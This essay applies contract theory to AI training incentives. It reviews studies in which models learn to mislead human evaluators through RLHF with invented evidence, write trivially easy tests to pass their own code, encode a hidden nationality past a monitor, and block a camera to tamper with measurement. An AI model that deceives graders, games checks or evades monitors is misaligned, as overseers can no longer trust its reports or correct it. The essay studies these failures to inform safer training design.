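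Unlike training, promising a system money doesn't change anything inside it. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) offered five AI models tips of up to a trillion dollars for correct answers, and also tried threats, such as kicking a puppy. They asked each of 198 difficult science questions 25 times per prompt, along with 100 engineering questions, and found no meaningful overall effect. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a smaller experiment of 240 runs, Su (2026) found no detectable effect of persuasive wording. Giving the system more resources raised its success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at almost five times the cost. Su treats such resources as an incentive if the system has to earn them, but they would probably have helped even if it didn't.

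Researchers disagree about whether a system comes to want what its developers graded it on. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward builds habits into a system without becoming its goal. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of training methods. The incentives described below depend only on the weaker claim that training makes highly graded behaviour more common.

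### Which assumptions about human advisors still hold

A human advisor can refuse a contract, and he can't pay out more than he owns. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) lists both as standard constraints in contract theory. Neither applies to a system in training. A developer can subtract 100 from every grade without changing what the system learns, because only differences between grades matter. The owner's consultant might well leave if she cut his fixed sum that way.

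Foster and Young found that deposits drove away skilled fund managers along with unskilled ones. A grade in training can count every loss in full without this problem, because no AI system will decline the job. But a penalty for a disaster has an effect only if the disaster happens during training. If a type of plan fails catastrophically once in 10,000 times and the developer grades 1,000 of them, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the graded plans will fail catastrophically.

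Dislike of risk is also no longer a factor. Ordinary training raises the average grade, so a guaranteed grade of 5 counts the same as an even chance of 0 or 10. The system is therefore like a consultant who doesn't mind risk, for whom the best share was the whole result. A trained system may still recommend cautious plans, perhaps because it learned from cautious writers, but nobody has to pay it a premium for bearing risk.

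Human advisors give up their own time when they work harder, whereas the developer pays for an AI planner's extra computation. Effort affects the planner's behaviour only if the grade penalises long answers or slow work, or if a limit on computing time means it must neglect one task to work on another.

One of the owner's remedies stops working when the advisor has no reason to limit effort. When the savings figure was flawed, she did best to offer a smaller share, because the consultant then put less effort into false savings. Halving all of an AI planner's grades has no comparable effect, because the same plans still get the highest grades. The size of the grades matters again if training includes a competing term, such as one that favours varied output. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) includes such a term in a principal-agent model where the language model is the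 agent.

The problem of private knowledge remains when the advisor is an AI. An AI planner may have absorbed more about freight contracts than anyone who grades it, and a grader can't reward it for revealing something that nobody can check. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives this information gap, together with misaligned goals, as the reason to study AI agents with economic theory. But a developer, unlike the client of a human advisor, can test the system on a thousand problems with known answers, then go back to an earlier copy that has no memory of the test and train it with a different grader.

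Reputation mostly stops being an incentive, because a grader usually scores each plan separately and the system has no career to protect. Training therefore has no exact counterpart to an advisor who copied his predecessor to look skilled, but a grader who likes familiar plans will still push a system towards them. Some products now keep the same AI agent running for weeks with its own mailbox and memory, and Su proposes letting its future resources depend on its record. The agent would then have some of the incentives that reputation gives a human advisor, but Su has tested this only in a simulation.

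Reputation and the law also fill gaps in human contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A person on the same terms would walk around the vase, since she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A court can fine the company that built the robot, but the fine doesn't affect the robot's training unless the company includes it. So in the condition for tampering, ΔW > c + dF, the penalty F is whatever the developer deducts from the reward, and d is the chance that the grader notices the tampering.

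### Averaging out luck

Another assumption in the models of human advisors is that the client sees only a few results. Suppose one style of plan saves the erratic factory an average of €10,000 a year more than another. A single year's result has a standard deviation of about €212,000, so the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 3,600 results for each style, far more than the owner will ever see. A developer with a good simulation of a factory could generate that many overnight, and would need only computing time to average out the noise that made result pay so expensive for the owner.

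A principal can run thousands of trials when the agent is a program, which no client could do with one consultant. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a learning algorithm spent 3,000 rounds testing 21 different shares of the result on an agent solving mathematics problems, and it settled on a share close to the one that theory predicts. But the agent's designers had already trained it to respond well to contracts, so we can learn little from the experiment about systems trained on grades alone.

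Averaging removes luck only if the luck differs from one run to the next. A developer who grades 10,000 investment plans on the share prices of the past decade still has only one decade of evidence. If technology shares happened to do well, every plan that favoured them will look good, and grading more plans won't correct this.

It also doesn't fix flaws in the measure. If moving an invoice into January adds €10,000 to the savings figure, that trick will show up in 3,600 results as clearly as a real improvement. With more runs, training can pick out even smaller tricks, including some that noise would have hidden in a human advisor's record.

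When outcomes are slow or expensive to produce, as with product launches or foreign policy, luck is as serious an objection to rewarding an AI planner for outcomes as it is for human advisors. The developer can grade the plans by judgment or test them in a simulation, but any error in the simulation is another flaw in the measure.

### Grades that still reward gambling

A system with no attitude to risk can still learn to gamble if its grade rises more for large gains than it falls for losses. Suppose a safe plan always saves €90,000. A risky plan has a 30 per cent chance of saving €400,000 and otherwise loses €200,000, so on average it loses €20,000.

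| How the developer grades | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average savings, counting losses | €90,000 | −€20,000 |
| Average savings, counting losses as zero | €90,000 | €120,000 |
| Chance of a pass, if savings must reach €100,000 | 0% | 30% |
| Chance of being the best of ten plans, if the other nine are safe | 10% | 30% |

Only the first method favours the safe plan. The second works like a hedge fund manager's fee, the third like a bonus for reaching a target, and the fourth like a contest with one prize. Human advisors often get one-sided pay because they can't cover large losses. That reason doesn't apply to an AI planner, but a developer may still choose a one-sided grade because it is easier to check whether a plan passed a test than to measure how badly it failed.

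More runs won't help if the developer grades each result and then averages the grades, because they only estimate the risky plan's 30 per cent more precisely. But if he tries each plan on 100 factories with independent luck, averages the savings and then ranks the plans, the safe plan beats the risky one almost every time.

### Guessing on tests

A test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" is also one-sided. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such tests help explain why AI models state falsehoods with confidence. They prove that under this kind of grading, admitting ignorance is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. For example, if a model's best guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns an average of 0.1 points and admitting ignorance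 earns zero.

If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns an average of

$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only above 75 per cent, and the guess at 10 per cent confidence loses 2.6 points on average. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

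The developer could get the same effect by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and zero for an error, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The two scales differ only by a constant and a multiplier, so the same answers score best on both. For a human advisor they would be very different contracts, because the scale with penalties could leave him owing money.

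Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Even if developers never train a model on these tests, they compare versions of it by their scores and keep the higher-scoring ones, which also favours guessing. On one test of factual questions, a model that got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong scored slightly higher than one that often declined to answer and so made far fewer errors.

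A hidden penalty for wrong answers would teach the model a single trade-off between guessing and abstaining, which it would apply equally to questions about an acronym and about the load limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they are serious. During training, developers can also reward a model for abstaining, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

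If an AI planner gets zero reward for reporting that nothing needs changing, the same as for a failed plan, it will learn to propose something, as the consultant paid a share of savings did. If the developer does reward such reports, someone has to check a sample of them, or the planner might learn to report that nothing needs changing whenever a case is difficult.

### Whether economic theory applies to trained systems

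Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue for applying contract theory to AI rewards. They treat a reward as an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Human contracts routinely have such gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect them to be unavoidable in rewards for similar reasons, including that designers can't think of everything.

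They acknowledge that people bring their own aims to a contract, whereas a designer chooses what an AI system is rewarded for. But when that reward differs from what people value, a system can do well on it at people's expense, much like an advisor with other interests. They also draw practical lessons from the economics. For example, engineers may need to reward a self-driving car less for speed than they could, so that a less reliable measure of courtesy to other drivers still affects how it drives. This works because it changes the relative weight of the two rewards, which shrinking every reward together would not do.

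Another suggestion is to reward a system for the later results of its work. For a program that labels photographs on a social network, part of the reward might depend on the network's size, advertising revenue or bad publicity. This would cover harms that the designers forgot to list, but a network has only one revenue figure each quarter, and thousands of other things affect it. A developer therefore couldn't average out luck as it can for a narrow task.

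The economist Robin Hanson has used the same theory to argue against some fears about AI. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described AI systems that game whatever standard people apply and gradually gain influence. Hanson objected that this scenario didn't fit the large economic literature on agency failures. Economists measure the cost of such failures partly by agency rents, which are what an agent earns beyond the amount needed to hire him, like the €12,000 surplus in Gromb and Martimort's contract.

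Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed that literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and concluded that it offers little evidence either way. Christiano told them that his scenario needed only ordinary rents, because most of the damage would come later, when AI systems used the influence they had gained. Most models are of little use for studying sudden accidents because they assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they can't show how likely a system is to do something nobody thought of. Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and warned that small changes in assumptions can change a model's conclusions.

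Hanson replied that people could make this complaint about theory in any field. He argued that real clients are often unaware of what their agents might do, so anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show it. Carlier and Davidson answered that a large gap in intelligence would make clients much less aware. Economists they had consulted also thought that the results of unawareness models mostly follow from the assumptions built into them. Hanson pointed out that supply and demand is also a simple model, and is still useful.

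Another dispute concerns enforcement. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, argued that Hanson's reassurance depends on institutions that can catch and punish AI agents. A commenter on Carlier and Davidson's post thought this took the word "contract" too literally, because people would delegate to an AI system by setting its motivations and would have nothing to take to court. For a planner in training, the commenter is closer to right, since the training procedure applies each grade automatically. Armstrong's worry applies to a system already in use, where a bad action may receive no grade.

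In another reply, Wei Dai questioned the claim that agents must earn rents when monitoring is imperfect, and Carlier and Davidson weakened "will" to "could". In Gromb and Martimort's model, the advisor earns a surplus because the owner can't make him pay for a failure. Training has no such limit, so the size of rents is a poor guide to what can go wrong. A developer loses when a bad plan gets the better grade, and the theory is more useful for that problem. It can show before training starts that counting losses as zero will reward gambling. But it can't list the false savings that the grade should exclude, because a principal-agent model starts with the actions its author has already thought of.

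## Experiments on AI systems graded by outcome or by judged quality

### Mathematics graded by answer or by step

School mathematics suits a comparison of outcome and process grading because people can check both the final answer and the steps leading to it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one version of a language model on final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned from those that reached the right answer, whatever their reasoning. Another version learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

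In the test, each version again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers took either the most common answer or the one a separate grading model rated highest. People then checked the reasoning in a sample of solutions with right answers.

| What the model learned from | How the researchers picked the answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
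| People's solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Grading model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's solutions | Grading model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Training on final answers gave almost as many right answers, and people had to supply only a number for each problem instead of a full solution. But more of those right answers came with bad reasoning. In one solution, the model claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the correct number of face masks. (The figures for reasoning are rough, because the human raters often disagreed.)

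Uesato and colleagues trained the grading model only on whether solutions ended in the right answer, yet it seemed to check the reasoning. Its verdicts on individual steps matched people's judgments 85 per cent of the time, but matched the labels it had trained on only 77 per cent. When they trained a model on this grader's scores instead of directly on final answers, false steps fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer.

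They also warn that mathematics may be a special case, because bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer there. In other work, bad behaviour can improve the graded result, as false savings did for the factory owner's consultant.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more human feedback. People labelled 800,000 solution steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, and a grading model was trained on the labels. The model then chose one of many solutions to each problem, and its choice was right 78.2 per cent of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a grader trained on final answers.

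The two graders had trained on different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data, and grading by step still did better. But they used the grades only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment doesn't show whether grading by step would still do better if that model were trained to get high grades. In the forecasting tournament, useful habits also predicted accuracy until the organisers rewarded them.

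A "step" in these experiments is a line of mathematics that a person can mark right or wrong. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* (2025), a theoretical paper, goes further and defines process supervision as revealing the true reward for each step. Most advice doesn't come in steps like that. When the engineer judges whether a consultant considered enough alternatives, he gives an opinion, and the consultant can learn what will satisfy him. Success with step grading in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that grading plans by judgment would work.

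Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only the correctness of the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that outcome rewards are easy to obtain when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step went wrong. Process rewards give more detailed feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if the designer specifies them badly.

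### Forecasters trained on real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model by rewarding accurate forecasts. They gave it 10,000 questions from Polymarket, with news headlines from before a chosen date, and asked for a probability for each. The reward was the negative Brier loss. Later versions also trained on 100,000 program-generated questions.

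The events had already happened, so the model could not tamper with them and its forecasts could not change them. Luck was harder to remove, because each real event happens only once. The researchers also couldn't train the model on the same questions twice, because it then memorised the outcomes instead of learning to forecast.

They tested the models on 1,265 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
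|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The trained model, combining seven runs | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Training closed about two-fifths of the gap in Brier score between the original model and the market. In a simulation, the trained model made $52 by betting on one share per question, while o1 made $39. If the questions were unrelated, luck would typically move such a total by about $14, so the trained model's profit is probably not just luck, but its $13 lead over o1 may be.

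The standard training algorithm had a flaw that resembles a contest with one prize. For each question, it compares several forecasts by the same model. It subtracts the group's average reward μ from each forecast's reward r and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

$$\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group are 90 per cent and half are 100 per cent. If the event happens, the forecasts of 100 per cent score 0.01 higher than the others. If it doesn't, they score 0.19 lower. On average they do worse, as they should under a proper scoring rule. But dividing the scores by their standard deviation makes the gap 2 in both cases. The forecasts of 100 per cent then score 2 higher nine times in ten and 2 lower one time in ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

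With this algorithm, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were within ten points of 0 or 100 per cent, and many were exactly 0 or 100. That share fell to 7.9 per cent when the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The scoring rule was proper in both cases, so the developer had changed the incentive through a line of training code that looks routine.

Some newer systems train on events that haven't happened yet. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an AI agent searches for evidence on open questions, gives a probability and receives a reward based on its Brier score once the answer is known. The researchers trained agents for eight days in a row, tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, and report that training improved the forecasts. An agent that can only search has little power over events, but if it could also publish or trade, the same training would reward it for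 making its forecasts come true.

Developers who don't want to wait for outcomes can use market prices as the target. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), this gives more frequent feedback but teaches the model the market's mistakes, including herding. Proxy scoring has the same drawback for human forecasters. Xu et al. also warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise whatever happened. If an event with a 60 per cent chance occurs, a forecast of 90 per cent scores better than a forecast of 60, and training reinforces the overconfident argument behind the 90 per cent forecast. Only averaging scores over many questions corrects this.

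### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues tackled the reward for guessing, using questions that have known answers. They asked the model for an answer and a confidence q, and rewarded it with

$$x-(q-x)^2$$

where x is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model earns the highest expected reward by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating q = p. If the reward were the Brier term alone, the model could give an answer with p = 0, state a confidence of zero and lose nothing. The expert who recommended project B because its failure was easy to predict had the same incentive. The extra point for a correct answer removes this incentive, as the success bonus does in the foreman's contract.

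The logarithmic rule wouldn't work here, although it is also proper. A wrong answer with zero confidence again loses nothing, while an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right, and honestly reported as such, earns an average of 0.5 for correctness and loses 0.69 for uncertainty. The model would score higher by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a similar reward works with any proper rule whose penalties are bounded.

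Researchers trained a small model on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often couldn't be sure of the answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets of questions, including mathematics and general knowledge.

| | Before training | Rewarded for correctness | Rewarded for correctness and confidence |
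|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, similar questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Correct, other questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness was right 63 per cent of the time and overstated its chances by 37 points, as expected if its confidence was near 100 per cent on every question. Its training had not graded confidence. Adding the Brier term to the reward almost eliminated the error in confidence on familiar questions, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

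The trained model had learned how often it was right overall, but it was only moderately good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.21, while a model that said 62 per cent every time would have scored about 0.24 and also been well calibrated. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. A developer who trains a planner this way would need to check the planner's confidence again on each new type of plan.

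### Models that learned to convince their graders

Most training on judged quality uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training improves answers or only makes them look better.

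In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. People checking code in a trial run had written two or three simple tests each, so the training reward copied them by rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest tests available.

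Human approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators also became less accurate. On the reading task, with a grader trained specifically for it, they misjudged 42.9 per cent of answers before training and 58.5 per cent afterwards, which is worse than chance. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent.

The model had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. Its programs were less readable and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, but they still failed on harder tests. Training made persuasive answers more common because they got higher grades, although nobody had told the model to mislead anyone.

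Process accountability also made forecasters' explanations more persuasive, but those forecasters were trying to be right. A model in training has no separate goal of being accurate that would limit how it persuades. It is closer to the Indian insurance agents who went along with customers' mistaken beliefs, except that the model learned to do this from its grades.

When judging programs, the evaluators earned $9 for being right and fully confident, $1 for being wrong and fully confident, and $2 for saying they were unsure. An evaluator who had no idea would therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, compared with $2 for admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule, so the evaluators' stated confidence is weak evidence of how sure they were. The approval figures are more reliable, because evaluators could still expect to earn more by picking the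 verdict they thought more likely.

More time or better tools would probably have helped the evaluators. But a busy client may have neither, and developers want to use AI planners on problems that are harder to check than these.

### Letting the grader see a simulated result

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether graders would judge advice better if they first saw its results. Their main example is a shopping assistant. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant knows which of three models has it. The customer asks questions, buys one of the models or none, and rates the assistant.

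A customer who rates the assistant straight away has to predict whether the television will be suitable. That prediction depends on what the assistant said, so the assistant can get a better rating by exaggerating. In the researchers' alternative, called hindsight simulation, the customer gives a rating only after a simulation shows whether the purchase met their needs.

For training, a large language model played the customer and simulated the results. The researchers scored the benefit to the customer as −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. An assistant trained on immediate ratings had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71, so at least 71 per cent of customers must have bought something unsuitable. When the assistant was trained on ratings given with hindsight,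 the average rating fell to 0.41 and the average benefit rose to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use assistants trained in both ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning about the product (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
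| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the assistants apart until they learned about the product. A developer who relied on immediate ratings would have slightly preferred the worse assistant. Immediate ratings create the same incentive as paying an advisor when the client accepts a recommendation.

The apparent conflict with Baron and Hershey's finding that knowing an outcome distorts reviewers' judgment comes from a difference in what the graders knew. Baron and Hershey's participants already knew everything the decision maker had known, so the outcome added only information about luck. The shoppers knew much less than the assistant. The outcome revealed whether the assistant had told the truth, so by the informativeness principle it should affect the grade.

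A simulated result is also quick to get, and the simulation doesn't need to be very good. When the researchers used the assistant's own smaller model as the simulator, the average benefit was still 0.12. They argue that errors in the simulation do little harm because the simulator doesn't see what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't gain by distorting the simulator's predictions.

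By that argument, the assistant can't persuade the simulation, but it could still steer customers towards whatever the simulation overrates. The risk was small in the shop, where working out a result only meant checking a product's features against a list. A simulation of a three-year cost-cutting plan would have to predict prices, competitors and the factory's staff, and training would favour plans that score well because of its mistakes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations.

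### Approval in advance, one step at a time

AI researchers call behaviour reward hacking when it earns a high grade in a way the designer wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on cases where an early step sets up a later one, such as choosing an easy standard and then meeting it, so that no single step reveals the problem.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. If a task has T steps, the credit for step i is

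$$r_i+r_{i+1}+\dots+r_T$$

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's opinion aᵢ of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

$$r_i+a_i$$

The overseer gives this opinion without seeing what the action leads to. An early action therefore gets no credit for secretly making a later reward easier to earn, even if the overseer never notices the trick. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

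Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a language model that had to write tests for a program and then write the program. A grader checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward was the share of these tests that the program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, in some cases all with the same expected output. It then passed them with programs that didn't solve the problem. With MONA, the reward was lower, but the programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

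Both methods used exactly the same grades. The only difference was whether writing easy tests got credit for the reward that came later. (To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it learned.)

A human consultant would be harder to discourage in this way. If he sets the baseline for the factory's costs in March and collects a share of the savings in December, he will still care about that share even when he is paid a fee for the March work. The owner would have to hire somebody else to set the baseline. A developer can get much the same separation within one AI system by choosing which rewards count towards which action during training.

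In another experiment, the model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

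The model given ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, which described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an identical English applicant's with more doubt. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's decisions changed. The model trained with MONA made about the best decisions possible without nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

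The experiment shows that a system can satisfy a reviewer of its process while getting its results another way, but it doesn't show that the penalty taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's grade so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still left them out. They think it was already disposed not to mention nationality before training.

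The last experiment tested measurement tampering in a simple grid world. An agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box, then pushed both boxes into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box, as the designers intended.

### What advance approval costs and where it fails

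Approval protects against these tricks only if it doesn't depend on the action's results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the decision. The first model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through its tone, and the hidden bias returned.

An overseer who asks somebody else to predict the results can run into the same problem. In the researchers' example, traders in a prediction market bet on how well the loan decisions will score. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the trick without understanding it. The traders would have acted honestly, but the market would have paid them only for accuracy, not for explaining why the score would be high.

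The overseer's judgment doesn't have to be very good. In the grid world, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval. When the errors were large, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed to do the task. Letting it plan a few steps further restored its performance, but letting it plan too far made it block the camera again. The best planning distance depended on how reliable the overseer was, and a developer who couldn't detect the cheating would struggle to find that distance.

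An AI trained with MONA also misses good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go-playing system AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later admired it. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The owner who specified ten days on each task missed out on €30,000 worth of her consultant's knowledge for a similar reason.

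The researchers prove that a system trained on approval will do at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do from each position onwards. The overseer only has to recognise a good next step, which is often easier than finding one. But systems trained on complete outcomes can perform better, and where the outcome measure is reliable, as in Go, there is little reason to give up that advantage.

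Approval in advance removes a model's incentive to tamper with later events, but tricks that take only one step remain possible. In the programming task, the model could write a program that just printed the expected results of its tests. A model also still has an incentive to impress whoever approves its actions, and can flatter the overseer or make a poor action sound useful, as Wen and colleagues' model did with wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend approval in advance for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could still detect and correct.

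None of these experiments trained a planner whose plans people then carried out. The shopping study came closest, but its participants only had to choose a product, and the researchers had given them their requirements. The owner's staff might ignore or botch an AI planner's advice, just as they might a consultant's. They might also put more effort into a persuasive plan, in which case grading by results would reward persuasion as well.
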